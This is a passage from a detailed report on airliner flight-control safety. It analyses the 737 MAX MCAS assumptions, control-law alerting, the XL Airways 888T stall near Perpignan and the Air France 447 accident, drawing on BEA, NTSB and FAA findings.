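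Airbus had told the December meeting that recent events provided no new information and did not affect the fleet's airworthiness. None of the 16 incidents had led to an accident, but 16 is too few to show that the risk is acceptably low. If the failure occurs once in a million flight hours, fewer than one in 1,000 failures can end in a crash to keep crashes from this cause below one per billion flight hours. Sixteen incidents without a crash are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a chance of losing the aircraft as high as 17% per failure. The stall warning had also sounded during six of the incidents, and Airbus linked three of these warnings to the crew's control inputs.

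The classification also relied on EASA's assumption that crews had basic handling skills and the training to apply the aircraft's procedures, but certification did not examine the exercises that airlines gave their pilots. A 2004 evaluation of the A330 found no need for specific training in particular failures. At Air France, pilots practised the loss of airspeed indications only at low altitude, and they told BEA that the exercise involved little or no surprise.

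Regulators changed the rules after Air France 447 crashed on 1 June 2009. That August, EASA ordered airlines to remove the older Thales airspeed probes from their A330s and A340s and to fit Goodrich probes in at least two of the three positions. The FAA and EASA later added ice crystals to the conditions in which probes on new designs must work. EASA also began to approve minimum training requirements alongside the aircraft, under rules that the European Union adopted in 2014.

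### The Boeing 737 MAX

The assumption about pilots failed again in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents. Boeing's safety assessment had relied on pilots to counter a malfunction quickly. The accidents did not involve fly-by-wire reversion, since the MAX's pilots move the elevators through cables and hydraulics, and the aircraft did not change to a simpler control law.

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, moved the stabiliser to lower the nose when the angle of attack was high. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack vanes at a time. False readings from one vane activated it repeatedly on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

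Boeing classified an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". The ban on single-failure causes applies only to catastrophic conditions, so the system could depend on one angle-of-attack vane. Boeing expected pilots to notice the movement, pull back, trim the nose up and, if necessary, switch off the stabiliser motor. A US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

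Pilots had to react quickly because the stabiliser kept moving. In its final form, MCAS could move it by 2.5° in a little over nine seconds. A pilot who reacted after four seconds would face about 1.1° of unwanted trim, and one who took ten seconds would face the full 2.5°. MCAS could also activate again after the pilot had trimmed the nose back up.

In September 2019, a US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) analysis of these assumptions found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the stabiliser movement but had not simulated the faulty vane that could cause it. On the accident flights, the false reading also set off the stall warning, which shakes the control column, and produced airspeed and altitude alerts. The pilots had to pick out the important problem from several indications, whereas the problem was much clearer in Boeing's tests.

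In Boeing's favour, its assumptions followed accepted industry practice, and one crew did respond correctly. The day before the Lion Air crash, that crew switched off the stabiliser motor on the same aircraft and landed safely. But of the three crews that had this failure in flight, only that one survived. A failure that only some crews handle fits the hazardous category, or a more severe one, better than the major category.

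The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the agency to have Boeing reassess every case on the MAX in which the safety assessment assumed an immediate and correct pilot response, taking into account all the alerts the crew might receive. It asked for the same review of other US-certified airliners, and for the FAA to tell foreign regulators about the problem. It also called for better methods of testing assumptions about pilots, and for standards for displays that help crews identify the most urgent fault.

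Boeing redesigned MCAS before the MAX returned to service in late 2020. The system now compares readings from both angle-of-attack vanes, activates only once per high-angle-of-attack event, and cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilot can counter with the column. These changes reduce the need for a fast response, which is better than expecting pilots to react sooner.

In December 2020, Congress passed an aircraft certification law that addressed the assumptions in manufacturers' safety assessments. The FAA cites the law in its 2024 guidance on section 25.1309, which tells manufacturers to document certain failure modes and pilots' response times to them. The NTSB had asked in 2014 for manufacturers to identify and justify the assumptions in their safety assessments of new technology. Regulators can challenge written assumptions more easily, but the guidance is voluntary, and a documented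 response time can still be wrong. The FAA's guidance on flight controls still measures exceptional skill against the average pilot. If "average" is taken literally, a failure that demands exactly average skill would be too difficult for about half of all pilots.

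## How does the crew know which control law is active?

When an Airbus changes to a simpler control law, a chime sounds and the cockpit displays change. The changes appear on a central screen, which lists faults and the actions required, and on each pilot's primary flight display, which shows attitude, speed and altitude. The crew depends on these cues because alternate law feels almost exactly like normal law in pitch.

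### What appears on the screens

The central screen shows "ALTN LAW" or "DIRECT LAW" in amber, followed by "PROT LOST", which means the aircraft has lost protections. The symbols on the primary flight display also change.

| Part of the display | Normal law | Alternate law | Direct law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks at the attitude limits | Green dashes | Amber crosses | Amber crosses |
| Low end of the speed tape | Speeds at which stall protection starts to act and reaches its limit | Speed at which the stall warning sounds | Speed at which the stall warning sounds |
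| Trim prompt | None | None | "USE MAN PITCH TRIM" |

The stall-warning marker is probably the most useful of these symbols in alternate law, because it shows how much speed the pilot can lose before the stall warning sounds. But it depends on air data. BEA explains that when the A330's flight control computers reject all three air data units, the marker disappears and a "SPD LIM" flag appears at the bottom right of the speed tape. The tape still shows the current speed, so a crew that has lost stall protection because of unreliable airspeed sees a speed that may be wrong and has no marker to compare it with.

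When a failure removes stall protection, the crew gets only an amber message and a single chime. The same failure often disconnects the autopilot, which sets off a louder alert with a red message, a master warning light and an alarm known as the "cavalry charge". The autopilot alert should be urgent, because nobody is steering until a pilot takes the stick, but that pilot needs to know almost as quickly that pulling too hard can now stall the aircraft.

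On the Boeing 777, the message "FLIGHT CONTROL MODE" means the aircraft is in secondary mode, and "PRI FLIGHT COMPUTERS" means it is in direct mode. Neither message lists the lost functions, so pilots have to remember them or look them up. This matters less than it would on an Airbus, because the 777 handles similarly in both modes and has no hard limits to lose.

### What the rules require

In 2024 the FAA amended its general rule on flight controls, *14 CFR 25.671*, to require appropriate alerting when an aircraft enters "any mode that significantly changes or degrades the normal handling or operational characteristics". The FAA's guidance applies the same test to lost protections. Alternate law barely changes normal handling in pitch, so whether losing the stall limit alone requires an alert depends on what counts as an operational characteristic. The text is ambiguous, though a sensible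 regulator would count the stall limit as one.

Section 25.1322 sets the priority of alerts. The current version comes from the FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010) and has three levels:

- Warning, in red: the crew must notice and respond immediately.
- Caution, in amber or yellow: the crew must notice immediately but can respond afterwards.
- Advisory, in any colour except red or green: the crew must be aware of the condition and may need to respond later.

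Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. All alerts must be easy to detect and understand, even when several appear at once. Designers must also limit false and unnecessary alerts.

Section 25.1302, which the FAA added in 2013, covers crew errors. It requires equipment to behave predictably and, as far as practicable, to help the crew manage the mistakes that designers can reasonably expect. The rule excludes errors of skill in manual flying. That exclusion is hard to apply in a degraded law, since a pilot may pull too hard because they think the stall limit still works.

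The US Department of Transportation's 2006 rule for autopilots is stricter about modes. It requires a display of the current mode, any mode waiting to engage, and every transition and reversion. For control laws, the manufacturer must first decide whether a change is significant.

### Research on missed mode changes

Regulators had good reason to worry about autopilot modes. In the 1990s Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, studied mode confusion, a person's belief that a system is in one mode when it is in another. They focused on autopilots, autothrottles and flight management computers, whose modes change many times on an ordinary flight, often without any action by the pilot.

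*Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation II* (1994) reports a study in which 20 airline pilots performed tasks in a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. The pilots handled routine tasks well but had trouble in unusual situations with little time. In one, they had to abandon a take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Most did not disconnect the autothrottle, which at that speed would push the thrust levers forward again after the pilot pulled them back and let go.

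Sarter and Woods then collected accounts of surprises from 167 A320 pilots in a 1997 survey and watched 18 pilots fly a full simulated A320 flight in a study published in 2000. Mode errors still occurred, but while a typical error on older aircraft was to select the wrong mode, on the A320 there were more chances for a pilot to intervene late, or not at all, when the automation did something unwanted by itself.

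*Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, 2007) reports an eye-tracking study of 20 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots checked speed, altitude and attitude far more than the mode labels, and they often missed automatic mode changes. Some looked at a label without working out what it meant for the flight.

These results do not show how often crews miss a change of control law. A change of autopilot mode is usually silent and marked only by a box around the new label for about ten seconds, while a change of control law triggers a chime and a written message. A change of control law is also rare enough to stand out. But it usually follows a failure that sets off other alerts, and the crew may never have seen one outside a simulator. The finding most likely to apply to control laws is that pilots can read a label without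 understanding its consequences.

In *Good Vibrations* (1999), Sklar and Sarter tested vibration on the skin as another way to signal a mode change. They gave 21 flight instructors visual signals, vibrations or both while the instructors did other cockpit tasks. With vibration, the instructors noticed more of the unexpected changes and responded faster, and they did no worse on their other visual tasks. This is encouraging because crews already have too much to read and hear. However, the experiment used only a few prearranged signals in a simulation. Many airliners also already shake the control column to warn of an approaching stall, so a vibration for mode changes would have to be unmistakably different.

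### XL Airways Germany Flight 888T

On 27 November 2008, an A320 crew lost control near Perpignan, France, while testing a stall protection that could not work. All seven people on board died. Albright reproduces much of the timeline from the BEA's investigation report, *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage* (2010).

XL Airways Germany was returning the aircraft to its owner, Air New Zealand, and the lease required a flight to check its systems. Two XL pilots flew while an Air New Zealand captain sat behind them and guided them through the checks, which his airline had adapted from a manual Airbus wrote for its own test crews. The XL pilots had no specific training for such a flight, and the Air New Zealand captain had prepared with two simulator sessions.

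Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the fuselage without covering the angle-of-attack sensors. Water got into two of the three. About 20 minutes after take-off, at 32,000 feet, the water froze and locked the vanes at 4.2° and 3.8°, normal angles for cruise. The monitoring system detected no fault because the two readings agreed.

The only indication that something was wrong was the message "CHECK GW", for gross weight, on a cockpit computer. The A320 estimates its weight in two ways, from the angle of attack and from the take-off weight minus the fuel burned, and the message appeared because the two estimates had drifted apart. The first method uses the lift formula, so if the measured angle stays fixed while the aircraft slows from 200 to 140 knots with the same flap setting, the calculated weight falls by half. The crew did not notice the message. Even if they had, they would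 have had to work out from a message about weight that the angle-of-attack vanes were stuck.

Air traffic control refused to let the crew perform test manoeuvres in general airspace, so the pilots fitted the checks in where they could. At 12,000 feet they put the aircraft in alternate law for about a minute, then returned to normal law. The next test was the low-speed check, in which the pilot slows the aircraft until the stall protection takes over. Airbus's manual specified 14,000 feet for this check and required a briefing on the minimum speeds. The captain first suggested postponing or skipping it, but he began it at about 3,000 feet once the aircraft was below the clouds. When he asked for the speeds, the Air New Zealand captain told him to slow down until the protection activated.

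The crew could not tell from the speed tape that they had slowed too much. The aircraft calculates the protection speeds on the tape from its current speed and angle of attack. Because the measured angle was frozen, the displayed limits were a fixed fraction of the current speed, so they fell as the aircraft slowed and the crew could never have reached them. If that fraction was 80%, for example, the tape would have shown a limit of 109 knots at 136 knots and 79 knots at 99 knots.

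| Seconds from the first stall warning | What happened |
|---|---|
| -35 | Level at 3,000 feet and 136 knots; the automatic trim starts moving the stabiliser nose-up |
| -7 | 107 knots, the minimum speed at which the protection should have held the aircraft |
| 0 | 99 knots, nose 18.6° up; the stall warning sounds and the crew applies full thrust |
| 10 | The aircraft changes to direct law while banked 50° to the right |
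| 15 | 138 knots, nose 7° up, wings nearly level |
| 18 | The nose starts to rise again; the captain pushes the stick fully forward |
| 35 | Nose 52° up; the abnormal attitudes law takes over |
| 37 | Speed falls below 40 knots |
| 62 | The recording ends at 340 feet and 263 knots |

The stall warning worked because the third vane was still moving. The captain responded with full thrust and forward stick, the standard technique at the time. But in the 35 seconds before the warning, the automatic trim had moved the stabiliser from 4.4° to 11.2° nose-up, its limit. According to Flight Safety Foundation, the rolling and pitching that followed made the measured airspeeds diverge. The computers treated this as a failure of all three air data computers and changed to direct law, which has no automatic trim. The stabiliser stayed at its limit, and "USE MAN PITCH TRIM" appeared on the pilots' displays.

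Nobody turned the trim wheel, and with the stabiliser fully nose-up and the engines at high thrust, full forward stick could not keep the nose down.

Five seconds after the change to direct law, the aircraft had regained speed and its wings were nearly level. This was probably the crew's best chance to trim nose-down or reduce thrust. But the prompt had appeared during a stall warning, with the aircraft banked 50° and the captain's stick at its forward limit. The stall warning continued for another four seconds and may have drowned out the chime for the change of law. The pilots were also used to the computers trimming for them. The conclusions reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives accurately list the crew's failure to recognise the stabiliser's position as a contributing factor, but few crews would have had much attention left for the prompt.

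The crew was mistaken about the aircraft twice, although the control law display was correct both times. Before the stall, the A320 was in normal law, but the protection could not act because its data was false. The display shows which law is active but cannot show whether the computers' measurements are correct. After the change to direct law, it showed the action the crew needed to take, but they did not take it.

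### Showing the angle of attack

A pilot who could see the true angle of attack would know how close the wing was to stalling, even with unreliable airspeed. BEA notes that the A330 does not show this angle directly to its pilots. In its earlier Perpignan report, BEA wrote that angle of attack was not a "piloting parameter". Albright finds this philosophy strange for an aircraft that relies so heavily on angle of attack. After Air France 447, BEA asked EASA and the FAA to consider requiring an angle-of-attack indicator.

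Angle-of-attack vanes can fail too. At Perpignan, an indicator connected to either of the frozen vanes would have shown a steady, reassuring angle while the aircraft slowed to a stall. The same would have happened on the A321 from Bilbao. On the A330 and A340, false stall warnings could still appear after the crew had switched off two air data units. AIN's *EASA Issues AD for A320/330/340 Flight Manuals* (2014) reports that Airbus therefore suggested using the flight path vector, a symbol that shows the direction in which the aircraft is moving, during the recovery.

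The flight path also provides a check on the vanes. With the wings level and no vertical wind,

α = θ − γ

where α is the angle of attack, θ the pitch attitude and γ the angle of the flight path, negative in a descent. In the seven seconds before the Perpignan stall warning, the aircraft lost 30 feet at a little over 100 knots, a path of about −1.4°. With the nose at 18.6°, the angle of attack was roughly 20°. The frozen vanes were still giving about 4°, before the usual correction for airflow around the fuselage.

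An indicator is therefore worth having if it also shows when the vanes disagree with each other or with this calculation. The calculation can expose an error of 16°, but it is too crude for flying close to the stall because a rising gust increases the angle of attack before the flight path changes. Pilots would also need to learn that the stall angle changes with Mach number and flap setting, or the indicator would have to move its limit mark to match.

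### Stating what has gone

A message such as "STALL PROTECTION LOST" would spare the pilot having to remember what alternate law means. Flight Safety Foundation reports that BEA made a related request in its Perpignan recommendations, asking EASA to study how to improve the standards for warnings when control laws change, or the training that helps crews recognise such changes and their immediate consequences.

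A pilot can read "PROT LOST" quickly but can't tell from it which protections remain. A complete list of what alternate 2 removes would take longer to read. The name of the law is also useful because it connects the failure to the pilot's training and checklists. A reasonable compromise would be to show the loss of stall protection first, keep the name of the law and leave the rest for a second page.

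The message "USE MAN PITCH TRIM" was in front of the crew at Perpignan and told them plainly what to do, so better wording would not have been enough. A spoken instruction or a vibration might have had more effect, but the stall warning was already sounding, and there was good reason to give it priority over speech.

### Showing fewer messages

On the A330, one loss of air data can fill the central screen with a list of separate faults. A designer could group the messages that have a common cause and show only the one that needs action first. This fits section 25.1322, which requires alerts to remain intelligible when several occur together. The FAA's guidance on flight controls similarly advises that indications that the controls are near their limits should balance the crew's need to know against unnecessary alerts.

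But a message that looks minor may be the only evidence of a serious fault. A designer cutting clutter would probably have removed messages like "CHECK GW" first, though it was the only sign that the vanes at Perpignan had frozen. Delaying or grouping such messages, and linking them to the fault they may reveal, would be safer than deleting them.

Choosing the most urgent message also requires a correct diagnosis. At Perpignan the computers diagnosed a failure of all three air data computers, when the actual problems were two frozen vanes and a stalling aircraft. A display that ranked messages by diagnosis might have put the air data fault first, whereas ranking them by what the pilot had to do next would have put the trim prompt first, because the stabiliser's position did not depend on any air data.

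## What happened on Air France 447?

On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled at about 38,000 feet and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. BEA concluded that ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes. Each speed display was wrong for about a minute at most, and the engines and control surfaces worked until impact.

Search teams found the wreckage at a depth of 3,900 metres in April 2011 and raised both flight recorders the following month. The recorders had stored the speeds shown on the left-hand display and the standby instrument, but not the speed on the right-hand display, in front of the pilot who was flying. BEA had to calculate much of what he could see, so that part of the reconstruction is less certain than the rest.

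### The crew before the failure

At 2:01:58 UTC, the captain left the cockpit for a planned rest, and his two copilots took over. The copilot in the right seat, who was flying, was 32 and had 807 hours on the type. His colleague in the left seat had 4,479. The captain had implicitly made the less experienced copilot his relief before the other arrived. According to the BEA, the left-seat pilot soon took the lead, although nobody had formally given him command.

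The aircraft was crossing the intertropical convergence zone, a belt of storms near the equator. The pilot flying had suggested several times that they climb out of the cloud, and BEA detected some anxiety in his insistence. The air was too warm for the aircraft to climb as high as he wanted. The captain left no instructions for crossing the zone. At about 2:08 the copilots turned 12° left, probably to avoid weather on the radar, and then slowed towards Mach 0.8. The turbulence stayed light. Nobody mentioned that ice crystals could block the probes.

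### Losing the automation

At about 2:10:04, the speeds from two of the three air data units dropped sharply within roughly a second. The autopilot disconnected. The drop also triggered the computers' check for sudden falls in speed, which put the aircraft in alternate 2B at about 2:10:05. The third unit's speed began to fall two seconds later, and autothrust disconnected.

Alternate 2B is the version of alternate 2 that applies when the flight control computers have rejected all three air data units, so the aircraft no longer had the gentle corrections or the displayed limit speeds. Some pitch gains also stop varying with airspeed and are fixed at values suited to 330 knots, the maximum speed with slats and flaps retracted. The BEA found that this hardly changes the handling in normal flight but can make the response unusual at very low speeds. At 185 knots, which this aircraft reached about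 a minute later, the dynamic pressure is less than a third of that at 330 knots, so elevator movements suited to 330 knots would be much too small.

The false speed also produced a false altitude. The A330's computers correct the measured air pressure for Mach number before converting it to altitude. When the calculated Mach number fell sharply, the altitude on the right-hand display dropped about 330 feet, as if the aircraft had started to descend. The pilot flying may have pulled back partly to regain height that the aircraft had hardly lost.

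The engines stayed at the power they had when autothrust disconnected. Autothrust had just reduced power to slow the aircraft, so the fans were turning at 84% of their reference speed, below the 95% required for level flight.

### The climb and the stall

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects; the right-seat pilot says "I have the controls" and pulls back |
| 2:10:10 | The stall warning sounds for about a second, then again briefly at 2:10:13 |
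| 2:10:16 | The left-seat pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 2:10:36 | The left-hand speed display is correct again, at 223 knots; the aircraft is at about 37,000 feet and climbing |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously; the pilot flying selects full thrust and pulls back |
| About 2:11:06 | All three displayed speeds agree, at 185 knots |
| 2:11:42 | The captain returns |
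| 2:11:45 | The measured speeds become invalid and the stall warning stops; the aircraft is at about 35,000 feet and falling at 10,000 feet per minute |
| 2:14:28 | The recordings end |

Just as the autopilot disconnected, a gust rolled the aircraft 8.4° to the right in two seconds. In normal law the computers would have countered the roll, but the direct roll control of alternate 2 left that to the pilot. He moved the stick rapidly, almost from stop to stop, and the BEA, based on a simulation, attributes the rolling that followed to these inputs. He did not have the roll under control until about 2:10:49.

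While correcting the roll, the pilot also pulled back on the stick. By 2:10:26 the nose had risen to about 11°, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute. The load-factor law was still working in pitch and would have kept the aircraft nearly level with the stick at neutral, so he needed moderate roll inputs but almost no pitch input. BEA suggests, as one hypothesis among several, that he had difficulty with this difference. That is plausible, because a pilot in alternate 2 has to handle roll and pitch differently with the same hand, and he had never flown this law by hand at high altitude.

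An A330 at that height can climb so steeply only by giving up speed. If thrust and drag cancelled out, the speed after a climb of height h would be

V₂ = √(V₁² − 2gh)

Climbing 3,000 feet from an initial speed of 237 metres per second (461 knots) would by itself reduce the speed to about 196 metres per second, a loss of roughly 80 knots. Drag slowed the aircraft further. The indicated speed fell from about 275 knots to 185, and at 185 knots a wing needs 2.2 times the lift coefficient it needs at 275 to carry the same weight.

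The left-seat pilot noticed the climb and several times asked the pilot flying to descend, who pushed the sidestick forward enough to slow the climb but not to stop it. At 2:10:49 the nose was a little above 6°, the angle of attack was just under 5° and the rolling had stopped. If he had kept lowering the nose, the aircraft would probably have kept flying. At 2:10:51 the continuous stall warning began, and he pulled back again.

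Even at full thrust, the engines could not accelerate the aircraft against the drag at such a high angle of attack. The automatic trim moved the stabiliser from 3° to 13° nose-up in about a minute, and it stayed there until impact. The abnormal attitudes law would have stopped the automatic trim, but it never activated. The computers had rejected all the air data, so an extreme angle of attack could no longer trigger it. Only an extreme pitch or bank angle could, and the aircraft never reached one.

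By about 2:12, the aircraft was falling through 31,500 feet at an angle of attack of around 40°. BEA thought that only a very determined crew that understood the situation might still have recovered it. The last recorded values were a descent rate of 10,912 feet per minute (108 knots) and a ground speed of 107 knots, so the aircraft was descending at an angle of about 45°. Its nose was 16° above the horizon, which gives an angle of attack of roughly 61° if there was no wind.

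### The flight without the pilot's inputs

BEA simulated the flight from 2:10:00 to 2:10:54. After that, the aircraft left the range of conditions that flight tests had covered, so the model was no longer valid. The engineers used the pilot's recorded inputs and added gusts until the simulated flight matched the recording. They found that without the pilot's inputs, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude would have varied little.

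This is strong evidence that the climb came from stick inputs and not from turbulence or a fault in the control law. The crew still had to stop the slow roll and add thrust. BEA notes that in this law an aircraft with too little thrust eventually stalls even if nobody moves the stick. But these corrections were small and not very urgent, and correct speeds returned within about a minute.

### What the displays told the crew

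The flight control computers detected that several Pitot probes were blocked, using a check Airbus had designed for that purpose. However, the cockpit screen listed only the consequences: the autopilot was off, autothrust was off and the aircraft was in alternate law. It showed no message that the measured speeds disagreed. It also gave a maximum speed, 330 knots or Mach 0.82, but no minimum, which may have led the crew to think the danger was flying too fast.

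The screen has seven lines for fault messages, and the messages changed order as new faults arrived. The left-seat pilot read them out in a disorganised way, then returned to them after asking his colleague to descend. Reading them took time he needed to watch the flight path. A pilot cannot easily see the other's sidestick, so he had to infer from the instruments what his colleague was doing.

He also switched the right-hand display to the third air data unit, apparently to give his colleague a valid speed. The third unit was still wrong, while the original one was about to recover or already had, so the switch prolonged the false reading.

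The cockpit was also noisy. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnection and the continuous stall warning. The crew never cancelled it. One of them pressed a lit button that cancels cautions, but the button that would have silenced the alert was the unlit one beside it.

The flight director, a pair of green bars on the primary flight display that show how to steer, added a more direct problem. A pilot follows it by centring the bars. The autopilot and autothrust stay off until a pilot re-engages them, but the flight director's bars return by themselves once enough of its data looks valid. The crew never switched it off, and the bars came and went as the probes froze and cleared.

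| Bars visible | Vertical command |
|---|---|
| 2:10:17 to 2:10:21 | Return to the cruise altitude |
| 2:10:26 to 2:10:36 | Climb at 6,000 feet per minute |
| 2:10:42 to 2:10:43 | Climb at 1,400 feet per minute |
| 2:10:47 to 2:11:40 | Climb at 1,400 feet per minute |

The flight director's first climb command apparently copied the climb the pilot had mistakenly started, since the aircraft was already climbing at 6,000 feet per minute at 2:10:23. The new mode appeared only as small text at the top of the display, and neither pilot called it out.

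The flight director bars commanded a climb during 49 of the 54 seconds in which the stall warning sounded continuously. BEA considers it likely that the pilot flying tried to follow them. His aircraft symbol stayed close to the horizontal bar and on average slightly above it. At times, the bar would have led him to a pitch of about 12.5°, which he knew from the stall procedure for take-off. However, the recorders did not store the bars' position, and BEA acknowledges that he may not have followed them.

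He may also have believed that the aircraft was flying too fast. He reduced thrust shortly before the continuous warning, later said "I have the impression we have speed", moved the thrust levers to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. When the probes cleared, the sudden rise in measured speed made the speed-trend arrow show an acceleration that was not happening. The stall also caused buffet, a shaking that pilots had learned to associate with high speed as well as with a stall, although on the A330 it occurs only near a stall.

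This would explain actions that otherwise make little sense together. Full thrust is a response to a stall, while idle thrust and a raised nose are responses to an overspeed. But the pilot's thinking is inferred from a few words and lever movements. Another possibility is that he still believed the aircraft could not stall. His colleague had read out the change to alternate law, but there is no evidence that he understood what it meant.

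### The stall warning that stopped

The stall warning failed to sound at times for two reasons, the first of which was probably an error in the measured Mach numbers. On the A330, the warning triggers at an angle of attack that depends on the Mach number and is much smaller in cruise than in slow flight. When the pilot first pulled back, the angle of attack exceeded the cruise threshold. BEA calculated that the second short warning should have lasted about two seconds longer and that another should have followed at 2:10:17. All three measured Mach numbers had probably become too low by then, so the computers used a threshold of about 10°, which suits slow flight, and the warning stopped.

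The crew heard two fragments of the stall warning, neither longer than a second. The left-seat pilot asked "what is that?" and neither pilot mentioned a stall. Based on the calculation, the warnings were correct but too short, and they could easily have seemed false to the crew.

The stall warning that began at 2:10:51 was correct and lasted 54 seconds. It stopped about three seconds after the captain returned to the cockpit, because the measured speeds had fallen below 60 knots and the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid. Air was meeting the Pitot probes at such a steep angle that they measured far too little pressure. The aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet per minute with its nose up and its engines near full power, but the stall warning was now silent.

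From then on, the warning could respond to the stick in the wrong direction:

1. A nose-down input lowered the angle of attack.
2. The measured speed rose above 60 knots, so the vane readings became valid again.
3. The angle was still at least 35°, so the warning sounded.
4. A nose-up input raised the angle again, the measured speed fell and the warning stopped.

A pilot who judged his actions by the stall warning would have learned to pull back. BEA found that the warning restarted ten times after 2:11:45, and that the pilot flying appears to have reacted to at least two of these restarts by pulling back. That is too few to show that the warning guided him throughout the descent. The 60-knot rule also can't explain the stall itself, because he had already pulled back through almost a minute of continuous warning. The rule probably most clearly harmed the captain, who had missed that minute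 and had to work out what was happening from intermittent sounds.

BEA asked EASA to review how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds. There is a good case for changing the rule that silences it below 60 knots. Airbus's concern about weak airflow over the vanes makes sense on a runway, but an A330 cannot fly at 60 knots at 35,000 feet. Such a measurement at that height means either a blocked probe or an aircraft that is no longer flying normally, and the crew needs the warning in both cases. The designer would only have to make the rule depend on whether the aircraft is airborne.

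### Thirteen earlier events and the TAM flight

BEA studied 13 cases of unreliable airspeed on A330s and A340s in cruise to find out how other crews had dealt with the same failure. The cases came from Air France, TAM, Qatar Airways, Northwest and Air Caraïbes Atlantique. All the aircraft were flying in unstable air between 34,000 and 39,000 feet, and some met much stronger turbulence than flight 447 did.

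The autopilot disconnected in all 13 cases. The control law changed to alternate every time, and in 12 cases it remained in alternate for the rest of the flight. The longest continuous loss of valid speed lasted 3 minutes and 20 seconds, over three times as long as on flight 447. Yet every aircraft stayed within its flight envelope. Unintended altitude changes did not exceed about 1,000 feet, and five crews deliberately descended after a stall warning.

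BEA found no sign that any of the 13 crews had applied the procedure for unreliable airspeed. In the first steps, done from memory, the crew switches off the autopilot, flight director and autothrust, then sets a known thrust and pitch, which is 5° at high altitude. The flight directors came back on in every case, which suggests that nobody had switched them off. In five cases the thrust stayed locked for more than a minute, and nobody tried to set 5° of pitch. Four crews did not identify the problem as unreliable airspeed.

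Most of these crews kept roughly the cruise attitude or descended, which was simpler than the procedure and worked. Failing to apply the procedure therefore does not explain why flight 447 crashed. Flight 447 differed from these cases because a pilot made a large, sustained pull on the stick. The 13 cases show that the procedure was a weak defence, because crews rarely used it even when they had time. However, BEA could include only events with good data, so the cases are not a random sample of all such failures.

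Statements from the crews of 17 similar events, including two of the 13, help to explain this. Some crews had trouble choosing a procedure among so many warnings. Others took the title of Air France's procedure, flight with "doubtful" airspeed (*IAS douteuse*), literally and did not think it applied when they were certain that their speeds were wrong. The procedure also tied its emergency steps to the flight being in danger, which crews associated with nearby terrain.

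The stall warning sounded in nine of the 13 cases. Only one of these warnings followed a distinct movement of the controls; turbulence at cruise speed caused the others. Many crews in the wider group thought the warning was inconsistent with what the aircraft was doing. The Air France pilots' response to the first two brief warnings was therefore ordinary, but this does not explain why they ignored 54 seconds of warning accompanied by heavy shaking.

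Re-engaging the autopilot was also risky. Seven crews did so during the event, two of them when a pair of airspeed readings agreed but were both wrong. An autopilot using a falsely low airspeed can move the controls in ways that don't suit the aircraft's actual speed. In December 2010, EASA told crews to wait until the airspeed readings had been plausible for 30 seconds before re-engaging it.

An earlier incident, on 12 November 2003, came closer to what happened on Air France 447. At least two Pitot probes iced up on an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM at 36,000 feet. When the autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled back, one of them as far as the stick would go, and the nose rose by 8°. The stall warning sounded several times, and the crew pushed forward hard in response. Over four minutes, the load factor swung between 1.96 g and −0.26 g, low enough to lift unbelted passengers out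 of their seats. The angle of attack reached 10°, and the altitude changed by less than 600 feet.

The BEA left the TAM flight out of the 13 because it had no report from the crew, but the flight shows that other pilots can also pull up sharply when the autopilot disconnects at high altitude. The TAM pilots then overcorrected in both directions, but they lowered the nose in response to the stall warning. The Air France pilot pulled up less sharply at first, peaking at 1.6 g, but he kept returning to a nose-up input.

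### Pilots, training, probes or cockpit

BEA does not assign blame, and both sides of the later argument could find support in its report. The case against the pilots is that the aircraft would have stayed near its altitude without their inputs and that neither of them ever mentioned a stall. The pilot's initial pull is understandable as a startled reaction, but his continued pull is harder to excuse. BEA could offer only possible reasons for it, including his earlier wish to climb and his preoccupation with the roll. It found nothing wrong with his seat position that would have made him pull by accident.

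Neither copilot had practised manual flying at high altitude. In training, their stall exercises took place at about 10,000 feet, where the margins are larger, and they knew when the warning was coming. It is therefore hard to tell how much of their poor handling was due to lack of practice.

The accident began with a fault in the pitot probes that the industry already knew about. Air France began a programme to replace the older model on 27 April 2009 and modified its first aircraft on 30 May, the day before flight 447 took off. A faster programme might have prevented the accident. EASA's August 2009 order also restricted the newer model, so regulators did not fully trust it either.

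The clearest remedies are in cockpit design. BEA asked EASA to study a dedicated warning for when the computers detect a problem like blocked probes. It also asked for a review of how the flight director reappears after it drops out, for its bars to disappear or give suitable commands during a stall warning, and for rules on when a stall warning needs its own visual signal. These changes don't depend on pilots reacting better under stress, but it is hard to say how much they would have helped a crew that did not react to a voice repeating the word "stall".

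BEA applies the idea of a common-mode failure to the crew. The safety case relied on the crew first to hold the aircraft steady with basic flying skill, then to diagnose the problem and so find the right procedure. Both defences depended on the same two people understanding the situation, and both failed when surprise disrupted that understanding. An assessment that treated the defences as independent would have overestimated the crew's chances.

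After the accident, EASA's test pilots flew the failure again in a simulator and confirmed that its severity was "major". This is weak support for the classification, because test pilots who expect a failure can show that an aircraft is controllable, but not how line crews will respond when it surprises them at night. In earlier incidents, pilots had already neglected the procedure and distrusted the stall warning. BEA concluded that the system for learning from incidents had concentrated on the probes and missed this pattern.

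### The courts

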